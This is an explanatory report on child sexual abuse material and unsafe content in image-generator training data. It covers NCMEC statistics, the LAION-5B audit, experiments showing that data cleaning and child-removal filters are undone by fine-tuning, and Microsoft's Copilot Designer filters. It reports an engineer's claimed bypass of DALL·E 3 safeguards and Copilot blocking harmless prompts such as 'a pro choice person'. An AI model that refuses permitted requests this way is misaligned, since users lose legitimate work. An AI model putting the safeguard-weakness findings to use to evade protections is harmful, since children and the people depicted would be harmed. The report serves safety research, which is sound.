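| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 1% |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000+ | 10% |
| Users uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate CSAM | 30,000+ | 2% |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ | 0.5% |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ | 0.2% |
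| AI involved in an unknown way | 200,000+ | 13% |

The last row uses a later figure from NCMEC, which had first given 133,000. With the higher number, the categories add up to about 1.5 million.

Amazon accounts for about three quarters of the increase over 2024. Its AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. Amazon's share of the increase is 77% if NCMEC counted none of those reports as AI-related, and about 75% if it counted all of them.

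The remaining 400,000 reports are still about six times the total for 2024, so Amazon's scan doesn't explain the whole rise. But NCMEC can't say how AI was involved in half of them. A separate count gives firmer evidence of generated images. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. That count covers files over three years, so it can't be compared directly with the number of reports in 2025.

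### What public access made possible

Amazon's figures became public because journalists and a senator asked about them. Outsiders can calculate the scan's precision from the numbers Amazon chose to release, but they cannot check Amazon's review or estimate how much CSAM the scan missed.

Thiel could do more with LAION-5B because LAION had published the material he needed for each step of the audit. He used the scores to decide where to start, the links to have PhotoDNA fetch the images, the CLIP numbers to find similar images, and the file hashes to check for matches with NCMEC's list. Other researchers had used the same access to look for different problems. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites audits by Birhane and colleagues that found hateful content, explicit images and racial slurs in two LAION datasets.

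Thiel suspected that models with secret training data had similar problems to varying degrees, and he argued that their datasets should be open to public audit too. He noted that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had better safeguards but came with less information about their training data. Checking a company's private dataset requires other arrangements, such as supervised access for an outside auditor.

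Publishing a dataset that contains links to images of abuse can also help people who want such images find them. LAION still publishes Re-LAION-5B, but researchers must now give their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading it.

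## The No Safe Dose experiment: how much cleaner data changes a model's output

Thiel's audit could not measure how much the illegal images in LAION-5B changed the models trained on them. Measuring this requires at least two models that differ only in their training data, like the pair OpenAI trained to check its DALL·E 2 filters. In May 2026 Friedrich and colleagues reported a larger comparison that, unlike OpenAI's, included rates. In November they added tests that changed one of their conclusions.

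### Seven datasets, one model

The researchers started with 7.94 million captioned images. LlavaGuard, a classifier that looks for nine kinds of unsafe content such as nudity, violence, weapons and hate, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. The researchers removed the flagged images to make a clean dataset and repeated them to make dirtier ones. They also built three smaller datasets. They then trained PRX, an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters, from scratch on each dataset with the same settings.

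Each finished model then generated 10,000 pictures, one per prompt. Nine thousand of the prompts were adversarial, meaning they were chosen to elicit unsafe pictures, and the other 1,000 were harmless. The last column shows the share of pictures that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe.

| Training images | Share unsafe | Unsafe images, with repeats | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
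| 7.94 million (original) | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Cleaning the original data lowered the rate by 4 percentage points, or about a fifth. In the other direction the curve flattens quickly, and going from 5% to 9.6% unsafe images added less than a point. Friedrich and colleagues summarise this with a formula in which p is the unsafe share of the training data and q the unsafe share of the output, both in percent:

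q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

According to the formula, output levels off at about 27%, and 1.2% of unsafe images is enough for half of the possible increase. The formula fits well, but a good fit was almost guaranteed because it has four adjustable numbers and the experiment had only four values of p.

Chance in training also affects the results. The researchers trained the clean and original versions five times each and generated five sets of pictures with every model. The clean models averaged 17.7%, with a range of 11.4% to 20.1%, and the original models averaged 21.8%, with a range of 20.6% to 22.9%. The exact spread is doubtful because the first row and first column of the published table contain the same five figures for both datasets, which looks like a copying error. However, the gap of about 4 points seems reliable, because a later pair of retrained models gave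 15.6% twice for clean data, against 20.0% and 19.7% for the original.

### The share of unsafe images or their number

A dataset with a larger share of unsafe images usually has more of them too. To separate the effects of share and number, the researchers first kept the share at 1.2% and changed the dataset's size. The model trained on 1 million images had an eighth as many different unsafe images in its training data as the one trained on 7.94 million, but the difference in their rates of unsafe output (21.5% against 20.6%) could be due to chance. At 100,000 images the rate rose to 23.5%, which the researchers attribute to the lack of variety in such a small dataset.

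No Safe Dose then put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 1 million, where they made up 9.6%. Unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, and the paper concludes that the share of unsafe images matters rather than their number.

Raising the share of unsafe images also meant repeating each one far more often, which complicates the comparison. Every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 images, or 25.6 million viewings in all. The model was shown each of the 96,000 unsafe images about 3 times at a share of 1.2% and about 26 times at 9.6%.

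The November revision addresses this with one more model. It trained on 0.6% unsafe data for twice as long, which doubled its exposure to unsafe images without changing their share. Its rate stayed within half a point of 18.4% throughout the second half of training. Doubling the share instead, from 0.6% to 1.2%, added 1.6 points. The result supports the paper's conclusion, but it comes from a single training run, and each of these rates has a sampling error of about 0.6 points.

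The result means that removing a given fraction of the unsafe images should help about as much in a dataset of 8 million images as in one of 1 million. Nobody has tested whether this holds for datasets with billions of images, such as LAION-5B.

### Ordinary prompts, adversarial prompts and the "17-fold" figure

On the 1,000 harmless prompts, 0.5% to 1.5% of each model's pictures were unsafe, and the rate was unrelated to the training data. On the adversarial prompts, the rate was 18.3% for the model trained on clean data, 22.8% for the one trained on the original data and 29.2% for the one trained on the dirtiest data.

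The first version of the paper called the result for the original data a "17-fold amplification", because 1.2% unsafe input led to 20.6% unsafe output. Friedrich and colleagues were comparing the share of unsafe training images with the result of a test in which nine-tenths of the prompts were adversarial. With harmless prompts alone, 0.9% of the same model's pictures were unsafe, a smaller share than in its training data. If one prompt in ten had been adversarial, the rate would have been about 3.1% and the "amplification" less than threefold. The clean model, trained on no flagged images, still produced 16.6% unsafe output, so most of the unsafe output behind the 17-fold figure did not depend on those images.

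The paper also reports that cleaning gives a reduction of about 10 points on adversarial prompts, but that figure compares the clean model with one trained on the 5% dataset, which the researchers had deliberately made dirtier. Relative to a model trained on the original data, the reduction is 4.5 points. Many of the adversarial prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and prompts, so they partly reflect real use.

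Cleaning worked much better for some subjects than for others. It lowered the share of generated pictures with nudity from 4.5% with the original data to 2.7%, almost half of the total improvement. Pictures of hate and self-harm did not become rarer. Weapons made up 37.5% of the flagged training images, but removing them lowered the share of generated pictures with weapons only from 3.7% to 2.9%. The researchers suggest that a model has to be trained on images of nudity to draw it well, whereas hate often depends on how ordinary things appear together.

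Image quality did not measurably fall. The main test compared 30,000 generated pictures with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, a statistical measure on which lower is better. The clean model scored 28.1 and the original 27.9. Scores on two other measures, how well pictures match their prompts and how much people would probably like them, also barely changed. But averages like these would hardly change if a single subject disappeared from a model's output, as guns did with OpenAI's filtered model. The cleaning also removed only 1.2% of the images, compared with about 5% for DALL·E 2.

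### What counted as unsafe, and in which images

The "0%" dataset excluded only the images that LlavaGuard flagged. The other three classifiers in the study flagged 1.7%, 2.4% and 12.8% of the original training images as unsafe. *LlavaGuard* (2024) reports an accuracy of about 94% even on test images with clear-cut ratings, and suggests that inconsistent human labels may prevent a higher score. If LlavaGuard wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless images, about 79,000 of its 96,000 flags would be false.

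The four classifiers also disagreed about the output, with estimates for the clean model ranging from 9.2% to 19.3%. One of them, Stable Diffusion's safety checker, matched human labels on only 59% of 400 generated images in a separate test by Leng, Chu and colleagues (*When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, 2026). All four still gave the clean model the lowest rate and ranked the main datasets in the same order, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

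A more serious limit is that all the images in the seven datasets were AI-generated. Most came from FLUX, a family of image models, and the rest from Midjourney. The datasets may contain fewer or milder unsafe images than the web does.

For the revision, the researchers also trained a model on 1.5 million real photographs from the web, after removing everything LlavaGuard flagged. About 23.1% of that model's pictures were unsafe, a higher share than for the model trained on the uncleaned synthetic images. The researchers did not train a matching model on unfiltered photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how much cleaning helps with real photographs, the case that matters most for a dataset such as LAION-5B.

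### Why a clean dataset still gave unsafe pictures

The 16.6% floor could mean that LlavaGuard had missed many unsafe images. To test this, the researchers trained again on only the 6.69 million images that all four classifiers labeled safe. The rate fell to 13.6%, so missed images may explain a few percentage points but probably not the rest.

In May, the researchers mainly blamed the text encoder. PRX uses T5-Gemma, a ready-made encoder trained on web text that nobody had cleaned for this experiment. The researchers retrained the generator with two other encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and a modified version called SafeCLIP.

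Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, describe how they made the modified version. They built 165,000 sets, each with a harmless caption and picture and an unsafe variant of both. Let T₀ be the original text encoder, T the new one, t a harmless caption and t\* its unsafe variant. Training pushed the new encoder toward

T(t\*) ≈ T₀(t) and T(t) ≈ T₀(t).

The generator then receives nearly the same numbers for an unsafe prompt as for its harmless counterpart, while harmless prompts work as before. When Poppi and colleagues put this encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4, unsafe output fell from 26.2% to 3.6% on prompts made the same way as the training captions. On a public set of user-written prompts, it fell only from 35.7% to 22.2%. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) later measured a larger drop on that public set, from 37.1% to 16.1%.

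The results for PRX were:

| Text encoder | Clean data | Original data |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

SafeCLIP lowered the floor by 42% compared with T5-Gemma and by 35% compared with ordinary CLIP, so some of the 42% comes from switching to a CLIP-type encoder. Cleaning the data helped by 3 to 4 points with every encoder, so a developer can combine it with SafeCLIP. Images from both CLIP-type models scored lower on predicted human preference than those from T5-Gemma, but SafeCLIP scored no worse than CLIP.

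This doesn't prove that the encoder causes the floor. Any encoder passes the user's request to the generator, so one that leaves out the unsafe part will reduce unsafe pictures wherever the ability to draw them comes from. A prompt filter would also lower the rate, but that wouldn't show that the lack of a filter had caused it.

The November revision withdrew much of the original explanation. The researchers computed the average difference between T5-Gemma's numbers for 400 unsafe and 400 safe prompts, then removed that component while the clean model was generating. Unsafe output was 15.6% without the removal and 16.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. This rules out only the simplest way an encoder could carry unsafe content. Friedrich and colleagues now attribute the floor mainly to the generator, which can combine things it learned from separate harmless images. A generator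 three times as large had almost the same floor, 16.3%.

Part of the floor may also be classifier error. A quarter of the way through training, the clean model had a rate of 33.5%, twice its final rate, probably because LlavaGuard misjudged half-formed pictures. In a later test, LlavaGuard did flag visibly broken images as unsafe. Errors on well-formed, ordinary pictures can't explain much of the floor, since the rate for harmless prompts was only about 1%.

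Few of the prompts that contribute to the floor produce an unsafe picture every time. The researchers ran 256 prompts through the clean model 16 times each. In those runs, 57% of the prompts produced no unsafe pictures, 2% produced only unsafe pictures, and about 40% produced both, depending on the starting noise.

### Harmless fine-tuning undid most of the gain

Developers usually fine-tune a model on attractive pictures before they release it. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned both models on about 3,100 such pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained on cleaned data and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model trained on the original data, so the advantage of cleaning shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.3.

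The paper emphasises the 6.9-point gap that remained in the comparison with the dirtiest dataset, but the smaller figure is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to clean ordinary data. SafeCLIP's advantage lasted better. After a shorter round of fine-tuning, 18.6% of the clean model's pictures were unsafe with SafeCLIP, compared with 24.5% with T5-Gemma.

The researchers think that fine-tuning made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, so that it could draw unsafe subjects more recognisably.

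### Newer open models produce more unsafe pictures

Greater capability may also explain why newer open models generally produce more unsafe pictures. Friedrich and colleagues found this trend in models released between 2022 and early 2026, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2 and Z-Image. Nudity stayed roughly level while self-harm increased, which would fit with developers filtering sexual images more thoroughly than other unsafe kinds. The models differ in data, design and training, so the trend can't show which of these is responsible. Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models and supplied computing power for the study.

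Leng and colleagues found more direct evidence that understanding prompts plays a part. They switched off all external filters and compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models, which handle text and images in one system. On a set of long, detailed unsafe prompts, 20% and 28% of the Stable Diffusion models' pictures were unsafe, compared with between 30% and 61% for the multimodal models.

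Much of Stable Diffusion's apparent safety came from its failure to draw coherent pictures. On 50 complicated unsafe prompts, its two versions produced garbled pictures 80% and 66% of the time, and the classifier labelled nearly all of these safe. The rates were almost the same after the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones, so the garbling was not a response to unsafe content. None of the other five models garbled more than 5.5% of its pictures. When the researchers translated the long prompts into Chinese, Stable Diffusion's unsafe rate fell to zero because it could not interpret them.

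The trend does not hold within every family of models. Leng and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found less unsafe output in successive versions of Stable Diffusion.

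## Removing children from training data: a test of a recommended safeguard

Friedrich and colleagues attributed most of the unsafe images from their clean models to the generator's ability to combine concepts learned from separate harmless images. Because of this ability, deleting known CSAM from a dataset, as LAION did, is not enough. A model that has learned what children look like from family photographs and what sexual acts look like from adult pornography may be able to combine the two without having seen an image of abuse.

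Child safety organisations therefore recommend keeping all pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. In December 2025 Creţu and colleagues published the first test of this safeguard. They removed pictures of children from two datasets, trained image models on the rest, and counted how many attempts it took to generate a picture of a child.

Their name for the general method is concept filtering. Let D be a dataset of captioned images, C′ a set of concepts to remove, and D_C′ all the entries whose image shows at least one of those concepts. The developer then trains on

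D \ D_C′

which means everything in D except D_C′. The concepts in C′ can be broader than the content the developer wants to prevent. US law defines CSAM as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18, so every such image shows both a minor and sexual conduct. Removing all images of minors, or all images of sexual conduct, removes the CSAM as well and leaves the model with only half of the combination. Removing all people would also work, as OpenAI showed with its small public version of GLIDE, but it makes a model useless for most purposes.

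Creţu and colleagues chose to remove minors because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

### What Thorn recommended and what companies promised

The child safety organisation Thorn wrote *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) with All Tech Is Human, a responsible-technology non-profit, and several AI companies. The document recommends that developers of open-source models make "best efforts" not to have both children and adult sexual content in their training data. Thorn rates the expected impact as "significant", its term for a game-changing measure, and expects the safeguard to hinder both direct misuse of a model and misuse after fine-tuning. To support this, the document cites research on how models combine concepts, but no test of the safeguard.

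A developer can follow this advice by removing either the children or the sexual content. The study tested only the removal of children.

In April 2024 ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI, committed to a set of accompanying principles (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). Invoke, which runs an image-generation platform, joined later. The principles are looser than the recommendation, because the companies promised to address the risk of combining depictions of children with adult sexual content in their training data but did not say how.

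About a year and a half later, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) published the companies' own accounts of their progress, which Thorn did not verify. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI only supplied links to existing reports. Of the eight companies with an entry on training data, only Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for film studios, described separating images of children from sexual content. It said its detector for sexual content was about 95% accurate and its tools for estimating age did worse. Mistral AI removes all nudity from its image data, which should also separate the two, but it did not offer an image generator of its own. OpenAI's entry is a single sentence about removing CSAM and other harmful content and reducing personal data. Two of the eight, Civitai and Invoke, said they do not develop models. An outsider can't tell from these accounts whether any large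 developer of image generators follows the recommendation.

### Finding the children in 2.3 million pictures

Creţu and colleagues worked with two public datasets of web images. CC3M has 2.3 million images, with captions that its makers cleaned up. LAION-Face has 34 million images, all of which show a human face, and most of its captions are untidy.

To remove the children, the researchers first had to find them. They compared more than 20 detectors, including programs that estimate age from faces, models that answer questions about a picture, and searches of the captions. For CC3M they used a sample of about 10,000 images of people that human annotators had already checked, of which 1,675 showed a child. Drawings, statues and partial views of a body counted too, since a model can learn a child's proportions from a statue as well as from a photograph. The best detector of each type performed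 as follows:

| What the detector used | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

The last detector flagged an image if a vision model detected a child or if the caption contained any of several hundred terms. It found about 100 more children in the sample than the image-only detector, but also flagged about 2,000 more images without children. Many of these errors came from matching terms inside longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration".

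The researchers used this detector on all of CC3M, and it removed 27% of the dataset. They estimate the number of children left from the share of images that show people (41.9%), the share of those that show a child (16.9%) and the share of children that the detector misses (6.1%):

2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800

By the same figures, roughly three quarters of the 617,000 removed images contained no child. The share of images in the dataset containing children fell from about 7% to 0.6%.

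On LAION-Face, the same detector had a recall of only 87.3% and left about 519,000 images of children, or 2% of the remaining data. A combination of two commercial services reached 92.4%, but labelling the whole dataset that way would have cost $23,400 and, with one request at a time, taken 33 years. The researchers estimated that their two best detectors would take between 10 and 476 years to process the more than 2 billion images in the English part of LAION-5B. A company could shorten this by paying to run many machines in parallel.

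Recall figures for child detectors also depend heavily on the test. An earlier study reported 99.0% recall for a similar vision model, but the study used only pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", and it did not count drawings.

### Counting attempts

No one can try every prompt, so Creţu and colleagues did not ask whether a filtered model could ever produce the unwanted picture. They measured how long a person would have to keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Their measure, Q, is the smallest n for which

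1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95.

A higher Q means a safer model. The formula can also be used to find the success rate r from a published Q. If Q is 12, then 12 attempts are enough and 11 are not, so r must lie between 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22.1% and 1 − 0.05^(1/11) = 23.8%. The model therefore produces the unwanted picture in almost one of every four attempts.

How high Q should be depends on how long a developer wants it to take someone to misuse the model. The paper adds the time needed to alter the model to the time needed for Q attempts, and gives 20 years as an example target. If one attempt takes 10 seconds, 20 years is enough for about 63 million attempts. For a developer to reach that target without relying on any other safeguard, the success rate would have to be below about 1 in 21 million.

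### A child wearing glasses

The researchers could not legally or ethically try to make CSAM, so they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in, with the glasses replacing the sexual content. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child.

For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on all the images and another on only those left after filtering, with the same settings, starting weights and order of images. They then generated 2,400 pictures with prompts for a child wearing glasses. They wrote some of the prompts themselves and found others through an automated search for wording that worked better.

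To judge the results, the researchers recruited 1,135 adults online. Each adult saw 12 pictures and rated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses. They also estimated the age of the youngest person in the picture. An average of five people rated each picture, and a rating counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident.

| Model | Q, CC3M | Q, LAION-Face | Average age, CC3M | Average age, LAION-Face |
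|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | baseline | baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, written prompts | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, automated search | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | baseline + 1 | baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Filtering made the pictures harder to generate. Koltermann (2026) reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a summary from the lead author's research institute, that it took up to about 10 more attempts. The unfiltered CC3M model therefore needed only two or three attempts, meaning it succeeded at least 63% of the time, compared with about 23% for the filtered one. The filter removed well over 90% of the children from CC3M but cut the success rate by only about two thirds.

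The larger effect was on age. After adjusting for differences in picture style and quality, the researchers found that children from filtered models looked 6.5 to 7.9 years older. The models had probably learned mostly from adults and from teenagers the detector missed. A sexual picture of a 15-year-old is still illegal, because a 15-year-old is legally a child. The shift may still matter, because offenders look for different ages and some US states punish offences involving younger children more severely.

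The shift also makes Q less certain. The people in the successful pictures had an average age of about 15, so many must have been close to 18, and raters often disagreed about whether a picture showed a child. If only pictures of young children had counted, the filtered models would have had a higher Q and the safeguard would have looked more effective.

Q omits much of the work in the automated search, which generated many pictures for each final prompt. The researchers showed raters only one of these, which a vision model had already labelled as a child wearing glasses. Even so, raters agreed with that label only about 30% of the time for CC3M and between 35% and 39% for LAION-Face. The figures for written prompts, 12 and 9, better indicate how many pictures a person would have to generate.

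### Fine-tuning brought the children back

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the safeguard. The researchers took less than an hour to fine-tune the filtered models on a small set of ordinary pictures of children. Afterwards, the CC3M model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. The children in their images still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models, so some effect of the filtering remained.

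Filtering also made no measurable difference when the researchers taught the models the appearance of a particular child. They used photographs of three child actors who had become famous after the datasets were collected, and did not publish the generated images. Only five people from the team's own circle rated the images, 30 images per model, so the test could have missed a small difference. The test covers a common kind of abuse, in which the offender starts with photographs of a real child.

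The safeguard may have failed because of the detector, and a model that had never seen a child might be harder to retrain. To test this, Creţu and colleagues used a subject that was certain to be missing from the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character released in November 2022, after the model had been trained. The model couldn't draw the character from its name or from any of 20 descriptions. After fine-tuning on a small set of pictures, it drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

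The name might have helped, because it contains *gatito*, Spanish for "kitten", and the model could already generate cats. So the researchers scrambled the letters into a meaningless word and repeated the test. This time the model needed more fine-tuning to add the glasses reliably, but it then succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts.

A test on one cartoon character, judged by one of the researchers, is weak evidence of how easily a model could learn to draw realistic children. But a model trained only on adults could already draw human faces, bodies and clothes, just as Stable Diffusion could already draw cats and other cartoon characters, so children would probably not be much harder to add than the cartoon character was.

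These results matter most for open-weight models. Thorn addressed its recommendation to exactly these models and expected it to hinder fine-tuning.

### Fewer playgrounds and older mothers

Filtering out pictures of children also removed the other things those pictures showed. To measure this loss, the researchers generated 50 pictures with each model for the single-word prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman".

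The LAION-Face model largely lost the ability to draw playgrounds. Raters' confidence that its pictures showed one fell by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale. The CC3M model showed no clear drop. The researchers suggest that removing children also removed most playgrounds from LAION-Face, where every picture contains a face and the faces at playgrounds are mostly children's, but left empty playgrounds in CC3M, where more than half the pictures have no people in them.

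Both filtered models could still generate images of mothers, but the women looked 12.5 years older with CC3M and 8.8 years older with LAION-Face. Young mothers often appear in photographs with their children, so the filter presumably removed more images of them than of older women. Images for "woman" showed no clear change in age. The researchers also noticed that more of the mothers wore head coverings, but they did not measure this.

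A standard measure of image quality showed almost none of this. It changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons, because it averages over many subjects.

Some of the damage might have come from the detector's many false positives, so the researchers trained two more models using stricter detectors that flagged fewer images without children. The mothers were no longer clearly older with LAION-Face. With CC3M, they were still more than 13 years older, and the model also drew fewer recognisable playgrounds. A more precise detector would therefore not solve the problem, since even a perfect one would remove every image of a playground with a child in it.

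These comparisons use only one filtered model for each detector and dataset. Friedrich and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe output could vary by several percentage points between models trained on the same data, so the smaller differences here may be partly due to chance.

### Larger models and services with other filters

The models in the study were much smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers expect the safeguard to work even less well on larger datasets, because the same detector would miss more images of children. They note that Q was lower for LAION-Face than for the much smaller CC3M. But the detector also missed twice as large a share of these images in LAION-Face, and they made up 2% of the filtered dataset, compared with 0.6% for CC3M. The experiment can't separate the effect of dataset size from the effects of these differences. The *No Safe Dose* results suggest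 that the share of unwanted images may matter more than their number. If so, a developer with a billion images and a very good detector could do better than this study implies.

The stand-in could also make the estimated number of attempts needed to generate CSAM too high or too low. Glasses are common in ordinary photographs, and some of the children that the detector missed were probably wearing them, so the filtered models may have been trained on pictures of children with glasses. A model whose developer had removed all CSAM would have had no equivalent examples. Glasses also change only a small part of a picture, while sexual content changes the pose and the whole body. Both differences suggest that real CSAM might take more attempts than Q indicates. On the other hand, the study covers only pictures with a visible face, and abuse images often have none. The researchers acknowledge that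 they can't check how well the stand-in represents CSAM, because doing so would be a crime.

The experiment also did not test the other way to follow Thorn's advice, which is to keep the children and remove the sexual content. Runway says it does this, and Stability AI tried it with Stable Diffusion 2. This approach would not affect images of playgrounds and mothers, but it depends on detecting sexual content reliably, and Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce nudity. The fine-tuning results probably apply to this approach too, since the Sprigatito result shows that a model can quickly learn a missing subject.

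For closed-weight models, the study measured data filtering alone, without the prompt filters, output filters and account bans that a company would add. The ten extra attempts that data filtering requires would become many more if other filters stopped most attempts. For example, a model that succeeds 70% of the time without data filtering and 23% of the time with it has a Q of 3 and 12, respectively. If the company's other filters block nine out of ten of the successful pictures in both cases, Q rises to 42 and 129. Data filtering then requires 87 more attempts instead of 9, and each one gives the company another chance to notice the user and close the account. This assumes that the other filters work equally well on both models, which nobody has tested. Creţu and colleagues call for research on such combinations, and warn that people who seek CSAM are unusually persistent.

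### Thorn's position

Thorn had never presented the safeguard as sufficient. The 2024 recommendations describe it as one of many measures, alongside testing models before release and removing abusive ones from hosting sites. Two months before the study appeared, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) warned that removing CSAM from training data "isn't enough" because models can combine concepts, and called for more companies to address that risk. It also urged developers of open-weight models to invest in safeguards that withstand later changes to the model. This recommendation comes close to conceding the point about fine-tuning.

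In the same month as the study, Thorn (2025) announced a new protocol with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The protocol builds on the earlier recommendations and adds new practices. The announcement does not mention the study.

The results fit the view that separating children from sexual content adds a useful layer of protection to a closed service, but they are much harder to reconcile with the "significant" rating for open-weight models. Creţu told Koltermann that filtering makes such pictures harder to generate, "but not hard enough to stop a determined user". She also said that many companies publicly support child safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they have adopted or how well those work.

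## Microsoft's image generator in 2024: refusing prompts by word list and by classifier

A company that runs an image generator as a closed service can refuse a request before the model generates an image. In early 2024, Microsoft offered OpenAI's DALL·E 3 through two products, Designer and Copilot Designer, and added its own filters. Within two months, the public learned of two failures, and Microsoft responded to the second partly by blocking certain words.

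### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, which temporarily blocked searches for her name. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the images to the message board 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people used Microsoft's Designer to make such images of celebrities. Microsoft replied that its rules prohibited this, and it added protections to Designer.

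Microsoft did not accept that its tool was the source and said it had found no evidence for the claim, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*. GeekWire reported that a spokesperson said the company had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution".

### Two complaints from a Microsoft engineer

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, had been warning about DALL·E 3 since December. He had no part in developing the image generator and tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

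His first complaint, which he reported inside Microsoft on 1 December 2023, was about a vulnerability that he said let him bypass some of the safeguards. The security team closed the case the same day because the vulnerability did not affect Microsoft's network or user accounts, and referred him to OpenAI. When OpenAI did not reply, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. He deleted the letter after his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded it.

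Microsoft and OpenAI told GeekWire that they had investigated and the technique did not bypass their safety systems. Jones had written in mid-December that the vulnerability still worked. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without seeing the companies' tests. The two sides may also have meant different things by "bypass", since a prompt can pass the first check and still produce a picture that the output filter withholds.

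The second complaint was easier to check because it involved no special technique. On 6 March 2024, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. His letter to the board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), mentioned an archive of more than 200 worrying images from Copilot Designer, some of which came from harmless prompts. For the prompt "car accident", the tool drew a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car. OpenAI had described this tendency in its DALL·E 3 system card five months earlier.

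*Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* reported that Tom's Hardware's own tests also produced offensive images. ChatGPT used the same model as Copilot, and Jones thought that much of the difference between the two came from the choice of filters. In *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, O'Brien (2024) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems.

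### The terms Microsoft blocked

By 8 March, Copilot refused the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. CNBC reported the change, and Stuff (2024) confirmed it. OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023) records that Microsoft had also blocked certain terms in November 2023, after people used its generator to imitate Disney's images. A spokesperson said the company was continuously monitoring its filters and adding controls.

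The new blocks also stopped harmless requests. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* describes how a reporter asked for a picture of "a pro choice person" and then "a pro life person". Copilot refused both, with a notice that read in part "sometimes even safe content can be blocked by mistake".

CNBC could still generate images of car crashes with pools of blood and mutilated faces. A plain request for an accident still produced women in revealing clothes on top of wrecked cars. Jones had singled out this problem in his letter to the Federal Trade Commission, and blocking words about abortion did not fix it.

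Copilot also refused to draw teenagers playing with assault rifles, but its message cited "my ethical principles and Microsoft's policies", whereas the notice about abortion terms said that some *words* might be blocked automatically. The wording suggests that a word list blocked the abortion terms and a language model refused the rifle prompt, but it is only a hint, since a company can attach any message to any filter.

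### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simplest prompt filter is a word list, which refuses any prompt that contains a forbidden term. Checking the list takes almost no time, and anyone can see why a prompt was refused. But the filter ignores context, so a ban on "breast" also blocks a request for a picture of a roast chicken breast. It also misses harmful requests that use none of the listed terms.

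A trained text classifier uses the whole prompt to estimate how likely it is to be harmful. In *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) trained one on about 250,000 examples, roughly 40% of them unsafe. The smallest version has 67 million parameters, very few for a language model. They assumed, from preliminary comparisons, that checking a short text would take less computation than checking an image. They reported 14% higher recall and 8% higher precision than four existing filters.

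The team also adapted a ready-made language model without further training and offered it with two thresholds for flagging prompts. The 0.95 threshold balances precision and recall, while the 0.8 threshold catches more harmful prompts but refuses more harmless ones.

Many of the examples used to train the classifier were not prompts, which limits how accurate it can be. The unsafe examples included abusive Wikipedia comments, descriptions of film scenes from a guide for parents, and captions from LAION's dataset. An insult is offensive to read but may not describe a picture. LAION's score rated the image rather than the caption, so an ordinary caption next to an explicit photograph could teach the classifier to flag ordinary words.

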